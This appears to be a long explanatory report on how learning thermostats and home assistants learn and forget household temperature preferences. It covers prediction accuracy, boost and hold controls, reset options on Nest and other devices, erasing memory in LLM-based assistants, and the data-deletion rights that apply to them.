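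The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because that person's model scored zero on a measure that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Most people are comfortable most of the time, so a model that always predicts "no change" can be right very often while missing every occasion when the thermostat should act.

*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant in data from Singapore who answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. The model trained on this person's answers was right 97% of the time but missed all six occasions when the person wanted a change.

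Hirsch and colleagues therefore also used macro-F1, a score that weights the three possible answers equally, however rare each one is. Random guessing scores 0.33 when the answers are equally common, and perfect prediction scores 1. Models trained on one person's own data reached a median of 0.51 for the 20 people in the Singapore data and 0.41 for 72 people the team followed for four weeks. Models that used data from similar people, which would spare a new user from having to give many answers, scored about 0.3. In the team's own data, heart rate had almost no correlation with what people wanted (0.02), while room temperature had a moderate one (0.45).

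Too little data may be part of the problem. The 72 people gave an average of 110 usable answers each, but their rarest answer came up only about seven times. Some people never gave one of the three answers, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the model. Better experiments might therefore produce better predictions. A home thermostat gets less feedback than these researchers did, however, because its users don't answer seven questions a day.

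Sensors are also sometimes wrong about whether anyone is home. One of Yang and Newman's diarists, a software developer in Arizona, was working at home when the Nest's motion sensor failed to detect him. The thermostat treated the house as empty and let it warm to about 80°F. He switched this feature off, but for the next six hours he still walked past the thermostat once an hour to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. In four of the ten diary households, the Nest wasted energy because it failed to detect that everyone had left.

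*Reef* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2017), a design study from Newman's research group, points out that comfort prediction is especially unreliable when people are ill or wearing extra clothes. It concludes that full automation is not feasible and explores thermostats that suggest changes instead. A wrong temperature also matters more than usual when someone is ill.

More sensors can supply some of the missing variables, and Auffenberg and colleagues make the stronger case on this point. Sensors are much less useful for deciding whose comfort should count, or for telling whether a household keeps its home cold by preference or to save money. Auffenberg and colleagues left homes with several occupants, and the balance between comfort and cost, to future work. Korus-Du and colleagues similarly argue that even when a personal comfort model is accurate for one person, acting on its prediction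 in a shared home may be impossible or unfair.

### Why mistakes go unnoticed

A thermostat can follow a wrong preference for months because people often notice its changes late or not at all. It changes the setpoint silently, and the room temperature changes slowly. By contrast, a listener hears at once when a music service picks the wrong song.

People also tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they realise. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) includes a diary study of 16 people with ordinary thermostats. One woman usually turned hers up from 64°F to 70°F when she came home in winter. She once forgot, and realised only after her husband had come home two days in a row and remarked on the cold.

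The same researchers went back to the Nest owners in August and September 2013, 12 to 21 months after installation. Fifteen people from nine of the original 19 households took part. They sent current screenshots of their schedules and of the Energy History, which shows when the heating or cooling ran, and the researchers then interviewed them about both.

In the first months, many of these owners reviewed the schedule and tried to improve it. One described this as almost a game. Another checked the schedule now and then "to see if it has added something crazy". A year later, many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the Energy History, and many had not looked for at least six months. Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy. Most now used it only to change the temperature directly.

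The screenshots surprised people in four of the nine households. The Arizona developer found that his air conditioning had been cooling the empty house at weekends. His "Away" temperature was 80°F, lower than the 85°F he used on working days, and he had apparently never changed it since installing the thermostat. A couple in Texas had left their thermostat in "Away" mode on a Friday and found that it had cooled the house over the weekend. In California, a wife said their two Nests had learned what temperatures the family liked at various times of day. Her husband then found that one of the thermostats had no schedule, although its learning feature was on.

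Some of these errors were in settings rather than learned preferences, but they stayed hidden for the same reason. Yang and colleagues observe that the owners would not have noticed the problems without the interviews. One man who had not checked his Nest for about a year said he had faith in it because "it's fancy and it lights up". The Californian couple and the Texan husband were among the nine people who said in 2012 that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, so satisfaction is poor evidence that a thermostat has learned correctly.

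The errors most likely to persist are those that waste energy without making anyone uncomfortable. If the house is too cold at breakfast, someone will eventually adjust the thermostat, but no one complains when the system heats an empty house or keeps it two degrees warmer than anyone needs.

Methods that count a lack of adjustments as satisfaction, as the Adaptive House's did, make this worse. They can't distinguish an owner who is happy with the temperature from one who has stopped checking it, so each day without a correction increases the system's confidence in a wrong preference.

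## What does a boost or a hold do, and should the system learn from it?

A boost or a hold sets what the heating does now. Whether the system should also learn from it depends on why someone used it, which usually only the household knows.

SmartThermo combined three rules in one prototype. The plus button worked differently in its two learning versions, and both versions had the same boost:

| Control | What the heating does | Learned preference model |
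|---|---|---|
| Plus button, direct learning | Follows the updated model | Updates |
| Plus button, indirect learning | Follows the user's setting for an hour, then the updated model | Updates |
| Boost, both versions | Runs continuously for an hour, then follows the model | Stays the same |

Alan and colleagues intended direct learning to help people understand that the system was learning from the settings they saved, and indirect learning to hide the algorithm's complexity. In both versions, a household that felt cold could press either a button that would affect later days or one that wouldn't.

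### A guest who likes it warm

The one-number Bayesian model shows how much this choice matters. Its starting estimate of 20°C counts as much as four requests. Suppose that a household has since asked for 20°C on 20 occasions, which is four to six weeks' use at the average rate of the households with a learning SmartThermo. A guest then comes to stay, and somebody asks for 23°C three times:

estimate after the visit = (24 × 20 + 3 × 23) / 27 = 20.3°C

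If the household had only just installed the thermostat, there would be no earlier requests to outweigh the guest's:

estimate after the visit = (4 × 20 + 3 × 23) / 7 = 21.3°C

With three boosts instead, the estimate stays at 20°C in both homes.

The established household would hardly notice a third of a degree, but the new one would have a house 1.3°C too warm after the guest had gone. It would have to ask for 20°C another 11 times to bring the estimate within half a degree. Marking exceptions therefore matters most when the thermostat is new and its owners are least likely to know which button marks them.

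The guest would notice the choice of rule more than the hosts would. In the established home, direct learning responds to the first request by heating to 20.1°C, while indirect learning heats to 23°C for an hour. A boost has no target temperature, so the temperature it reaches depends on how fast the house warms up.

Three requests may also come from a single evening. An override in the indirect version lasts an hour, so keeping the room at 23°C for four hours takes four requests, and the model updates after each one. Two such evenings would raise the established household's estimate to 20.75°C. The calculation treats the eight requests as independent evidence, although they all have the same cause. A designer could prevent this by making the override last longer or by counting each evening once.

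### A wrong model and a daily boost

The opposite error occurs when the model is wrong and people use the boost to work around it. Suppose the system estimates that a couple prefers 18°C, again with the weight of 24 requests. They have a baby and now want 20°C every morning, so they press boost when they get up. If the system doesn't learn from boosts, a year later the estimate is still 18°C and they are still pressing the button. The SmartThermo researchers logged every boost for their own analysis, so they would have had a record of such a habit, but the learning algorithm would not have used it.

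If the couple asked for 20°C with the plus button once a day, the estimate would reach 19°C after 24 days and 19.5°C after 72. Learning this slowly protects the model from guests, but with direct learning the first request would raise the temperature from 18°C to less than 18.1°C. Parents who want a warm room would probably give up on the plus button and press boost, the one button that can't correct the model. Indirect learning largely avoids this problem, because the plus button gives them 20°C for the next hour.

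The system needs to learn from corrections to keep its model up to date, but learning from exceptions makes the model less accurate. A boost button lets the user, who knows the reason for the request, decide whether the system should learn from it. This works only if people understand how their choice of button affects later days, and think about that while they are cold.

SmartThermo's boost could also only add heat. To make the house cooler for a guest, a family would have had to press minus, which the system learned from, or switch off hours in the schedule and remember to restore them. *Schedule Override*, part of the manual for Honeywell's T4 thermostat, describes a more flexible control that lasts one or two hours. The user can set a higher temperature as a boost or a lower one to economise while out.

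### Learning from some overrides

Designers can make a system learn only from repeated overrides, as older Nest thermostats do after their first week. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* gives the example of someone who starts getting up half an hour earlier and adjusts the thermostat each day. The thermostat soon learns the new time.

Two similar changes are enough to alter the schedule, so the rule filters out a guest who stays one night but not one who stays the weekend. Requiring five days in a row would filter out the weekend guest, but the early riser would have to adjust the thermostat by hand all week. A higher threshold protects the schedule from longer visits but delays corrections. Owners can't mark an exception from their phones either, because changes in the app affect the schedule exactly as changes on the thermostat do.

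A Bayesian model could instead count a boost as weak evidence. Suppose the user chooses a temperature for each boost, and the designer gives boosts four times the error variance of ordinary requests, so each boost counts a quarter as much. Three boosts to 23°C for the guest would raise the established household's estimate to only 20.1°C. The couple with the baby would no longer have a frozen model, but they would need one boost a day for 96 days to raise its estimate from 18°C to 19°C.

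Asking the household is more promising, because the answer can supply the missing reason. The fourth-generation Nest asks before changing the schedule if the owner chooses "Suggestions". Google's *Welcome Guide Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* shows a sample message, "Update Comfort temp to 70?", and the explanation "We noticed you like it a little warmer". The thermostat maker ecobee has a similar feature called Schedule Assistant. According to ecobee's *Save more on your energy bill, automatically*, it sends the owner a new schedule when the household's routine no longer matches the old one. The owner can accept the new schedule, change it or save it for later. The feature needs an occupancy sensor, and ecobee doesn't say whether it also takes overrides into account.

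Similarly, a thermostat could show a prompt offering to make the change permanent after the third or fourth boost at about the same hour. The couple with the baby would accept, and a family with a guest would refuse. Neither Google nor ecobee describes such a prompt for recurring boosts or holds.

Google's sample message is written as if the owner likes the house warmer, but someone may have turned up the heat for a visitor or a child with a cold. "Is this just for now?" would be a better question. The person who answers may also not be the one who changed the temperature, since the message goes to a phone and anybody in the house can turn the dial.

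### How an override ends

Most overrides end after a fixed time, at the next scheduled change or when somebody cancels them. Take a schedule that sets 20°C from 06:30, 16°C from 08:30, 20°C from 17:00 and 16°C from 22:30. Somebody turns the heating up to 22°C, and the setting lasts until:

| Time of request | One-hour timer | Next scheduled change | Next change, but at least two hours | Indefinite hold |
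|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:35 | 09:35 | 17:00 | 17:00 | Somebody cancels it |
| 19:00 | 20:00 | 22:30 | 22:30 | Somebody cancels it |
| 22:20 | 23:20 | 22:30 | 00:20 | Somebody cancels it |

An override that ends at the next scheduled change may last more than eight hours or only ten minutes. Someone who turns up the heating at 08:35 and then goes to work will heat an empty house until 17:00, unless the thermostat detects that everyone has left. If they turn it up at 22:20, the override ends ten minutes later and the control seems not to work. This may be what annoyed the Nest owner who called the device "arrogant".

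The two-hour minimum comes from Sensi, Emerson's thermostat brand. Sensi's *Why doesn’t my thermostat go back to the schedule?* explains that a new temperature lasts until the next scheduled one, but for at least two hours. This solves the problem at 22:20 but not the one at 08:35.

A timer is more predictable. According to Switchee's *I have a timer set up*, the thermostat returns to its schedule around three hours after a resident changes the temperature, whatever the time of day. Three hours covers most of an evening, but if a guest stays a week, someone would need to renew the override several times a day. An indefinite hold suits a long visit better, but someone has to remember to end it, because the learned schedule has no effect until then.

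A learning thermostat may not return to its earlier temperature when an override ends. When a one-hour override ended on the indirect version of SmartThermo, the thermostat chose a new setpoint using the updated model and the energy price at that moment. Most of its users thought it returned to the setting they had saved before.

### What current thermostats offer

Google offers a hold on the fourth-generation Nest Learning Thermostat and on the plain Nest Thermostat, which Google says does not use Auto-Schedule. The Nest Thermostat E and the first three generations of the Learning Thermostat have no hold. Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* suggests using a hold to keep visitors comfortable. A hold at the energy-saving "Eco" temperature can continue indefinitely, but any other hold lasts up to 24 hours, so a week's visit takes at least seven. Google's instructions use the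 word "boost" for heating hot water, which the owner can do for 30 minutes, one hour or two hours.

ecobee gives its owners more choice. ecobee's *Settings Object*, a reference page for software developers, lists the ways in which a hold can end by default: after four hours, at the next scheduled period, never, or after asking the user each time. Some models also offer two hours.

Other companies' software can also set holds on an ecobee, and these last indefinitely unless the software requests otherwise. According to ecobee's *Set Hold*, the one exception is during a demand-response event, when an energy company adjusts its customers' thermostats to reduce peak demand. The hold then ends when the event does, even if the software asked for a different time.

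Owners of tado° heating controls use the app to choose, for each room, how long a change made on the device will last. Jurian notes in *Can I adjust my heating/cooling manually on my devices?* that with the company's older devices they must choose this beforehand, so anyone who turns up a radiator for a guest gets the duration already set. When everybody goes out and the system switches to Away mode, an override set to last until the next automatic change ends, but one on a timer keeps running.

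Hive, a heating-control brand sold in Britain and Ireland, lets the user set the temperature and length of a boost, according to Hive's *How do I boost my heating or hot water*. A system could learn more from such a boost than from a SmartThermo boost, which recorded no desired temperature. Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?* distinguishes a temporary hold from a permanent one. The table shows how these overrides end and whether the makers' instructions for them mention learning.

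| Product and override | How it ends | Do the instructions say whether the system learns from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen), hold | At a chosen time within 24 hours; an Eco hold can be indefinite | No |
| Nest Thermostat E and older Learning Thermostats, ordinary adjustment (no hold) | With learning off, at the next scheduled change | Yes: after the first week, from two or more similar changes; with learning off, never |
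| ecobee, hold | At a set date and time, after a number of hours, at the next scheduled change, or when cancelled | No |
| tado° X, manual control | At the next time block, after a timer, or when the user resumes the schedule | No |
| Hive, boost | After 15 minutes to six hours, or when the user stops it | No |
| Honeywell Home, hold | Temporary: at the next scheduled change. Permanent: no set end | No |

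The omission probably doesn't matter for some of these products. Honeywell Home's *Does the T9/T10 thermostat have any learning capabilities?* mentions only that the thermostats learn how long the home takes to heat or cool. If that is all they learn, a hold can't cause them to learn a wrong preference.

Older Nest thermostats learn preferences but have no hold, so owners who want to keep the temperature a guest chooses out of the schedule can turn learning off for the visit. Google warns that the thermostat then treats every adjustment as an exception, even one that somebody makes repeatedly. It therefore also misses changes that the owner would have wanted it to learn.

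The missing information matters most for the fourth-generation Nest, which has both a hold and a schedule that learns. An owner can hold only the current temperature or a preset one, so to hold a guest's preferred 74°F, the owner may first have to set the thermostat to 74°F. Google says the thermostat learns from temperature adjustments, so it may learn from that change even if it doesn't learn from the hold. Owners can check by watching for the learning message when they change the temperature.

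## What does a reset erase, and can a user erase only the mistaken part?

Someone who finds a wrong preference in a learning thermostat usually wants to erase only that preference. The reset commands on a Nest erase more than that, and turning learning off doesn't erase anything.

### Five actions on a Nest

Google's *Restart or reset a Nest thermostat* and the company's instructions on learning describe five actions that are easy to confuse:

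| Action | Models | Erases | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn learning off | All that learn a schedule | Nothing | The schedule |
| Clear the schedule | All that learn a schedule | Every entry; on the 4th gen, also the learned temperature preferences | Other settings |
| Reset Smart Schedule learning | 4th gen | The learned temperature preferences | Probably the schedule |
| Reset Home/Away | Thermostat E, and Learning Thermostat up to the 3rd gen | What the thermostat has learned about when people are home | The schedule, which has its own reset |
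| Factory reset | All | All personal settings, including the schedule | Links between the account and any separate temperature sensors (older models) |

Learning restarts from whatever is in the schedule, so a mistake there can remain after a pause in learning. If a guest's stay changes a family's schedule in January and the family turns learning off until March, the thermostat will start again from the guest's temperatures unless somebody has edited them.

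Google recommends that owners reset Smart Schedule learning if their routine has changed significantly, and warns that they can't undo the reset. The thermostat keeps learning afterwards, so if a family resets the learning while a guest is still there, the thermostat will learn the guest's temperatures first.

This command also means that the fourth-generation Nest stores learned preferences separately from the schedule, although Google describes no screen where an owner can read them. Google does not explain what resetting the preferences does to the schedule. It probably leaves the schedule unchanged, because a separate command clears the weekly schedule and resets the preferences too. If the schedule is unchanged, an incorrect setting of 19°C at 7 a.m. would still take effect the next day. The owner would have to change it by hand or clear the whole week, including the correct entries.

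On older models, clearing the schedule erases both the entries people typed in and those the thermostat learned. The Minnesota developer who had entered his whole schedule by hand would have lost all of it by clearing it. Owners of a Thermostat E who have turned learning off can replace the cleared schedule with a "Basic Schedule" based on a national average.

The Home/Away reset affects what the thermostat has learned about whether anyone is home. Google suggests it for owners who have moved the thermostat to another room or remodelled the house, and says the device will learn its new location in a few days. The reset might help if the thermostat often treats an occupied house as empty, but it won't correct a wrong bedtime temperature. Google lists no such reset for the fourth-generation thermostat.

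A factory reset suits someone who is moving out and leaving the thermostat behind. Google advises owners to record the wiring and other settings, such as the type of heating system, beforehand. Afterwards they have to set up the thermostat again and add it back to the app. A restart, listed next to the factory reset in the fourth-generation thermostat's menu, erases nothing.

### When is it quicker to start again?

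A reset saves most effort when a model has learned a great deal that is no longer true. Take the one-number Bayesian learner again, with its starting estimate of 20°C worth four requests. A household asks for 20°C 60 times, and then its circumstances change and everybody wants 22°C. After n requests for the new temperature,

estimate = (64 × 20 + n × 22) / (64 + n)

The estimate takes 192 requests to reach 21.5°C, which is more than six months at one a day. Resetting the model first changes the 64 in the formula to 4, so 12 requests are enough. History length matters less on an older Nest, where two similar adjustments can change the schedule.

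A reset helps only if the starting estimate is a better guess than the learned one. Suppose a household has asked 60 times for 22°C, and a guest then asks six times for 18°C. The estimate falls from 21.9°C to 21.5°C. A reset would lower it to the starting estimate of 20°C, and the household would need 12 requests to bring it back to 21.5°C.

Most systems learn more than one number, so a reset also erases what they have learned correctly. If a model has separate estimates for five parts of the day and only the evening one is wrong, a full reset returns all five to 20°C. A family that wants 22°C all day would then need 12 requests to correct each estimate, or 60 in all, and 48 of those would only restore the four estimates that were already right.

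While the family is retraining the model, a guest's requests distort it as much as they would on a new thermostat. Google doesn't say whether clearing an older Nest's schedule also restarts its first week of learning, when it copies single adjustments instead of waiting for two similar ones.

In a shared home, a reset erases everyone's preferences. If a thermostat hasn't recorded who made each adjustment, a person who moves out can't take only their own preferences with them, and one partner can't reset the model without also erasing the other's preferences.

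### Letting old requests fade

A model that gradually discounts old requests needs fewer resets. Suppose each new request reduces the weight of everything before it, including the starting estimate, by 5%. The total weight then never exceeds 20 requests, because at 20 the 5% loss equals the one request added. After the same 60 requests for 20°C, this model needs 27 requests for 22°C to reach 21.5°C, or 28 if the household had used it for much longer. A reset model needs only 12, but with discounting nobody has to decide when to reset, and estimates for other parts of the day stay as they are.

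However, a guest who asks for 18°C on twelve days would lower this model's estimate from 20°C to about 19.1°C, compared with 19.7°C without discounting.

The prototype smart-home assistant in *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) instead gives older records less weight. It runs a small language model on a local computer. When somebody gives an ambiguous command such as "movie night", it suggests what to do and records the action that the user confirms or corrects. The next time, it retrieves up to ten records of similar occasions and uses a weighted average to estimate whether each device should be on. A record loses about half its weight in seven days, a period the researchers chose to match weekly patterns in the home.

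The effect of that rate depends on how often a command comes up. Suppose someone leaves a lamp on for nine weekly film nights and turns it off for the tenth. By the eleventh, AdaHome's formula gives just under a 50% chance that they want the lamp on, so one exception has almost cancelled a nine-week habit. If the film nights had been daily, the chance would still be 85%.

In the researchers' tests, AdaHome's choices were consistent with the user's preferences 88% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a system that added past interactions to the language model's prompt. AdaHome learns only whether devices should be on or off. Lim and colleagues left out temperatures, which they say need a different representation.

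### Removing only the mistake

A mistake is easiest to remove before the system learns from it. In the indirect version of SmartThermo, the model updated only after the user saved a change, so a user who pressed plus by accident could correct it before saving. This keeps accidental presses out of the model, but not a temperature the family deliberately saves for a guest.

Once the model has updated, the system can still remove a single request exactly if the estimate is a simple average. In the guest example, the established household had the equivalent of 24 requests for 20°C and three for 23°C, which add up to 549 and give an estimate of 20.3°C. Deleting the guest's three requests gives

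(549 − 3 × 23) / (27 − 3) = 20.0°C

Erasing only a guest's requests leaves the model with the estimate it would have had if the guest had never come. To do this, the system must keep a record of each request, and the user must be able to find the ones the guest made.

Deleting a mistake leaves in place any corrections people made in response to it. If the hosts had asked for 17°C three times to cool the house down again, removing only the guest's requests would leave an estimate of 19.7°C. The hosts would have to remove their own corrections too.

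Deletion is harder with a neural network. Each example changes many of the network's internal weights, and those changes affect how it learns from every later example, so the system can't just subtract one example's effect. The sure method is to retrain the network without that example. This would be extremely expensive for a large language model. Retraining a small model of one household's heating would cost much less, but it would be possible only if the manufacturer had kept the other requests.

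Editing the learned value is often simpler because the user doesn't need to know which requests caused the mistake. On older Nests, an owner can change or remove schedule entries one at a time. The thermostat's learning doesn't change entries set manually, so the mistake can't return to them, but they also won't update when the household's routine changes. Google doesn't say whether removing an entry also discards the adjustments that produced it.

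A designer who lets users edit a learned preference has to decide how much weight to give the new value against later requests. Suppose a user changes the estimate from 20°C to 22°C. If the new value keeps the weight of 64 requests, three requests for 19°C will lower it only to 21.9°C. If it has the weight of four, as after a reset, the same three requests will lower it to 20.7°C. SmartThermo restarted its learning from the edited values.

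In "Suggestions" mode, the fourth-generation Nest asks for the owner's approval before it changes the heating schedule. This leaves the model as it is, but lets the owner check its conclusions before they affect the heating. In "Automatic" mode, the app only tells the owner afterwards what has changed. Owners who have turned off push notifications have to look for suggestions in the app's inbox, and may never see them. Google doesn't say whether rejecting a suggestion makes the thermostat disregard the adjustments that led to it. If the thermostat still uses them, it may make the same suggestion again.

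### Marking exceptions

With exception flagging, the system would learn from ordinary adjustments without asking, and users would mark only those it should ignore. This would prevent the mistake without requiring users to understand the model. Yang and Newman proposed it because they doubted that people would put up with a special training period, or regularly check a device's decisions, for something as minor as a thermostat.

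Yang and Newman thought this would be easy to build but hard to design well, because people may not know at the time that an action is exceptional. People might find it easier to tell afterwards, but then the system would have to ask them to review old adjustments, and it wasn't clear how or when to ask.

Their doubt matters more when users don't realise at the time that they are making an exception. The Californian family knew that the daughter's visit was temporary, so a button for marking exceptions would probably have worked for them. But someone who turns up the heating because they feel shivery may not know until the next day that they are ill. By then they may have made several adjustments and remember only roughly when.

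If users could tell the thermostat to ignore everything it learned between two dates, they could handle both cases without having to find each adjustment. With a simple model and a dated record, this is no harder than deleting one request. In an earlier example, a twelve-day visit lowered the estimate from 20°C to 18.5°C, and erasing those twelve days would restore it to 20°C. The Nest instructions on resetting and learning don't describe such a command.

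### Preferences stored as sentences

Home assistants built on language models can store preferences in a form people can read. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) describes a prototype whose memory file contains statements such as "The user prefers the AC set to 21 degrees at bedtime". A reader can see the temperature and when it applies, and can tell whether the entry is wrong. The prototype had tools for creating and changing such entries. In testing, it used its memory tools in 15 cases where the request hadn't mentioned memory, so a wrong entry could affect answers on other subjects.

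Some assistants can limit a preference to a particular situation. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) describes a prototype that runs entirely in the home and keeps separate records for each user. If a user says they like the bedroom light at 40% when reading, the prototype uses that level only when they mention reading. In the same way, a family could store a cooler setting for a daughter's visits without changing its usual preference.

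Users can also tell Trail to forget something, and it prompts them to clarify if the request is unclear. But when a request identifies a device rather than a saved nickname, Trail removes the preferences for that device. Someone who wants to erase a light's reading level may therefore lose other preferences for that light. In 100 simulated homes, Trail correctly handled 75.6% of the requests that tested its memory, compared with 42.5% for a language model that had the whole conversation in its prompt. These figures combine results for storing, using, updating and forgetting information.

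*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose memory systems on 135 requests to forget something, placed in 50 long synthetic conversations. The test covered six memory systems with up to three language models, and two of the models with the whole conversation in the prompt. To pass, a system had to stop giving the information, resist five kinds of attempt to extract it, keep unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar ones. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none.

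That standard is stricter than a heating control needs, because few people will try to trick a thermostat into revealing an old setting. Two of the separate scores are more relevant. One measures whether a system stops giving the information when asked directly, and the other whether it still answers questions about unrelated facts correctly after the requests. The best score on the first was 53.6%, from a model with the whole conversation in its prompt, but that model scored only 46% on the second, often just replying that it didn't have the information. The memory system that forgot best scored 40.6% on the first and 74% on the second.

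Some of the systems could not delete anything, and one stored the request to forget as a new memory. Another deleted facts nobody had asked it to remove, including the user's street address.

Replacing a fact worked better than erasing one. With the two stronger models, every system scored at least 61.9% on requests to replace an old value. Telling an assistant "I like 20°C at bedtime" may therefore work better than asking it to forget 21°C. Requests to forget everything from a given period were among the hardest, although a family may want exactly that after a long visit from guests. A thermostat with a simple model and a dated record could easily forget a given period.

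### Memories made from other memories

It is hard to make an assistant forget something, partly because assistants write new memories based on old ones. After the daughter's visit, an assistant might note that the family likes a cool house. If somebody then deletes the original request, the note remains. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that most systems with a way to forget only reduce the influence of old records over time, as AdaHome does. Others let users delete a visible record, but not the summaries made from it.

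*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a way to erase those summaries too. The system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the language model's input when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to one message therefore makes every memory derived from it unreadable. In one test, an attacker with all the stored files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 "forgotten" secrets after ordinary deletion, but none after deletion with this system.

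The disadvantage is that it also erases memories that had nothing to do with the deleted message, if the model happened to have that message in view. When a user erases a random 1% of messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about 0.99 to the power f:

| Messages in view | Chance that the memory survives |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 130 | 27% |

In one study, erasing 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. The system could repair much of the damage by rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages. An assistant that keeps small, separate notes about heating would therefore lose far less when somebody erased a mistake than one that keeps a general profile of the household.

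### What can users see and delete?

Google and Amazon offer home assistants that remember what people tell them. Except during setup, Ask Home, the assistant in the Google Home app, saves information only when someone asks it to or confirms that it should, according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*. By contrast, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memory entries studied without a detected command from the user.

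Google's instructions for Ask Home explain only how to delete all saved information at once. Its Gemini app offers finer control, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. T3's review of the Google Home Speaker, *I’m always forgetting where I put my things*, reports that users can delete single details from the speaker's memory. Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+, keeps notes that users can manage by voice or in the app, according to Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* and *Manage Remember This with Alexa+*.

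| Assistant | View | Change | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Home | Ask about one item or everything | Not explained | Everything, after confirming |
| Gemini app | Open the list of saved information | Edit single items | Delete single items |
| Google Home Speaker | Ask by voice | Not explained | Single details, by voice or in the Google Home app |
| Alexa+ | Ask by voice or open the notes in the Alexa app | Ask for a note and then change it | Archive one note or all of them |

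Amazon uses the word "archive" here, not "delete". It also warns that anybody using a supported device on the account can access the notes, which in a shared home may include guests.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) is a study of people who use language models. Its participants wanted to see, edit and delete individual memories. One asked for a "timed deletion function", which would work well for preferences learned from a guest, because the family could set an end date when the guest arrived.

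Google gives separate instructions for erasing information saved in its assistant and for erasing what a Nest thermostat has learned from adjustments. Telling Ask Home to "forget everything you remember" therefore probably leaves the heating schedule unchanged.

### Data on a company's servers

Deleting a company's records about a household is separate from erasing what a device has learned. By default, Google keeps a history of requests to Gemini for Home for 18 months and uses it to improve its services, including by training AI models. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* explains how to delete one request, a day's requests or those from a chosen period. It doesn't say that deleting requests changes what the thermostat has learned. A user who deletes a spoken request for 23°C may still have 23°C in the thermostat's schedule.

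According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the company may keep other records after customers delete their voice recordings and transcripts, so that Alexa can remember their preferences. Data may also remain on an Echo or a phone, and Amazon may keep using systems it has already trained on the deleted data. Until deletion is complete, Alexa may still use the data to personalise its responses.

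*What should AI forget?* (2026) notes that users often misunderstand what deletion achieves. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) found that deleting a single message to Google's Gemini can leave the information in the assistant's replies in the same conversation.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR give people a right to have organisations erase personal data about them. A heating history linked to an account holder will usually count as personal data, because it can show when that person gets up and goes out. The right applies only in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. A company can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. It normally has a month to respond to a request.

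These laws bind companies but not families running their own homes, because they exempt purely personal or household activities. A guest could ask a manufacturer to erase data about them, although the company might be unable to tell which adjustments the guest made. The guest couldn't use the GDPR to make the host reset a thermostat that stores all its data on the device.

Both laws also give people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which is closer to what the Californian owner wanted. But a manufacturer could reply that its record was accurate, since somebody did turn the temperature down on those days. The thermostat's inference from that record was wrong, and Xie and colleagues note that deleting inferences is a recognised difficulty in data protection law.

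## What did households do when given both a boost button and a reset?

In the SmartThermo trial, households boosted regularly, but those with a learning version also changed its settings by hand, which reset the learning. Alan and colleagues concluded that people boosted for exceptional situations "rather than resetting the learned preferences". Their usage figures only weakly support that conclusion.

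### Thirty homes and £100 each

The researchers delivered about 3,000 letters around one city and enrolled the first 30 households that had broadband and suitable central heating. Each home received a wireless room thermostat, a tablet and a small computer that connected the thermostat to the researchers' server. Participants ranged from a 22-year-old student to a 91-year-old retiree, and almost all had more education than average.

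The researchers assigned households in rotation to three versions, ten households to each: direct learning, indirect learning, and a manual version on which users set a temperature for each price themselves. The groups ended up rather different. Four of the ten people who signed up in the direct group were retired, compared with one in the indirect group. People who are at home all day need more heating and have more chances to adjust it.

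Energy prices came from the British wholesale market in January 2014, with the most extreme values removed. *People's Interaction with Future Autonomous Energy Systems in Their Everyday Lives*, Alan's PhD thesis (2016), lists them in full. Prices followed a clear daily pattern, averaging about 22 pence at 5 p.m. and never rising above 15 pence between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

The researchers calculated each day's charge against the £100 from the hours the boiler had run and the prices at the time. An hour of boost at 35 pence used seven times as much of the budget as an hour at 5 pence. People kept any money left over, which gave them a reason to respond to prices but probably also made them watch the thermostat more closely than they would at home with an ordinary bill.

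The researchers then interviewed 26 of the households for an average of 34 minutes. Because the researchers report no trust scale, what we know about people's feelings comes from these interviews. *Save Money or Feel Cozy?* (Shann, Alan and colleagues, 2017) presented the same trial to researchers who work on autonomous agents.

### A reset inside an editing screen

In the learning versions, saving a change to the sliders on the settings page also reset the system. After a warning, it erased what the system had learned and emptied the table of past entries. Someone who only wanted a warmer house when the price was highest had to give up the whole history, and the only way to clear the history was to save a slider change.

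Correcting a single price band was also difficult. The learning algorithm assumes that the preferred temperature falls in a straight line as the price rises, so the sliders always had to form a straight line, and moving one could move the others. If they stood at 20, 19, 18 and 17°C, raising the first by one degree would shift the whole line to 21, 20, 19 and 18°C. A woman with the manual version, which had the same linked sliders, said her household would have preferred to set each one separately. The researchers noticed that the household had only moved the first slider, so it had never changed the slope of the line.

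The manual version had sliders on its home page and plus and minus buttons that moved them. Boost was the only button on that version that gave a household an hour of extra heat without changing its standing temperatures.

### What people pressed

The table gives each group's average over the four weeks. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much households differed.

| | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
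|---|---|---|---|
| Boosts | 17.5 (14.1) | 7.3 (4.3) | 14.2 (11.3) |
| Temperature changes on the home page | 36.7 (52.8) | 13.3 (14.4) | 18.5 (22.8) |
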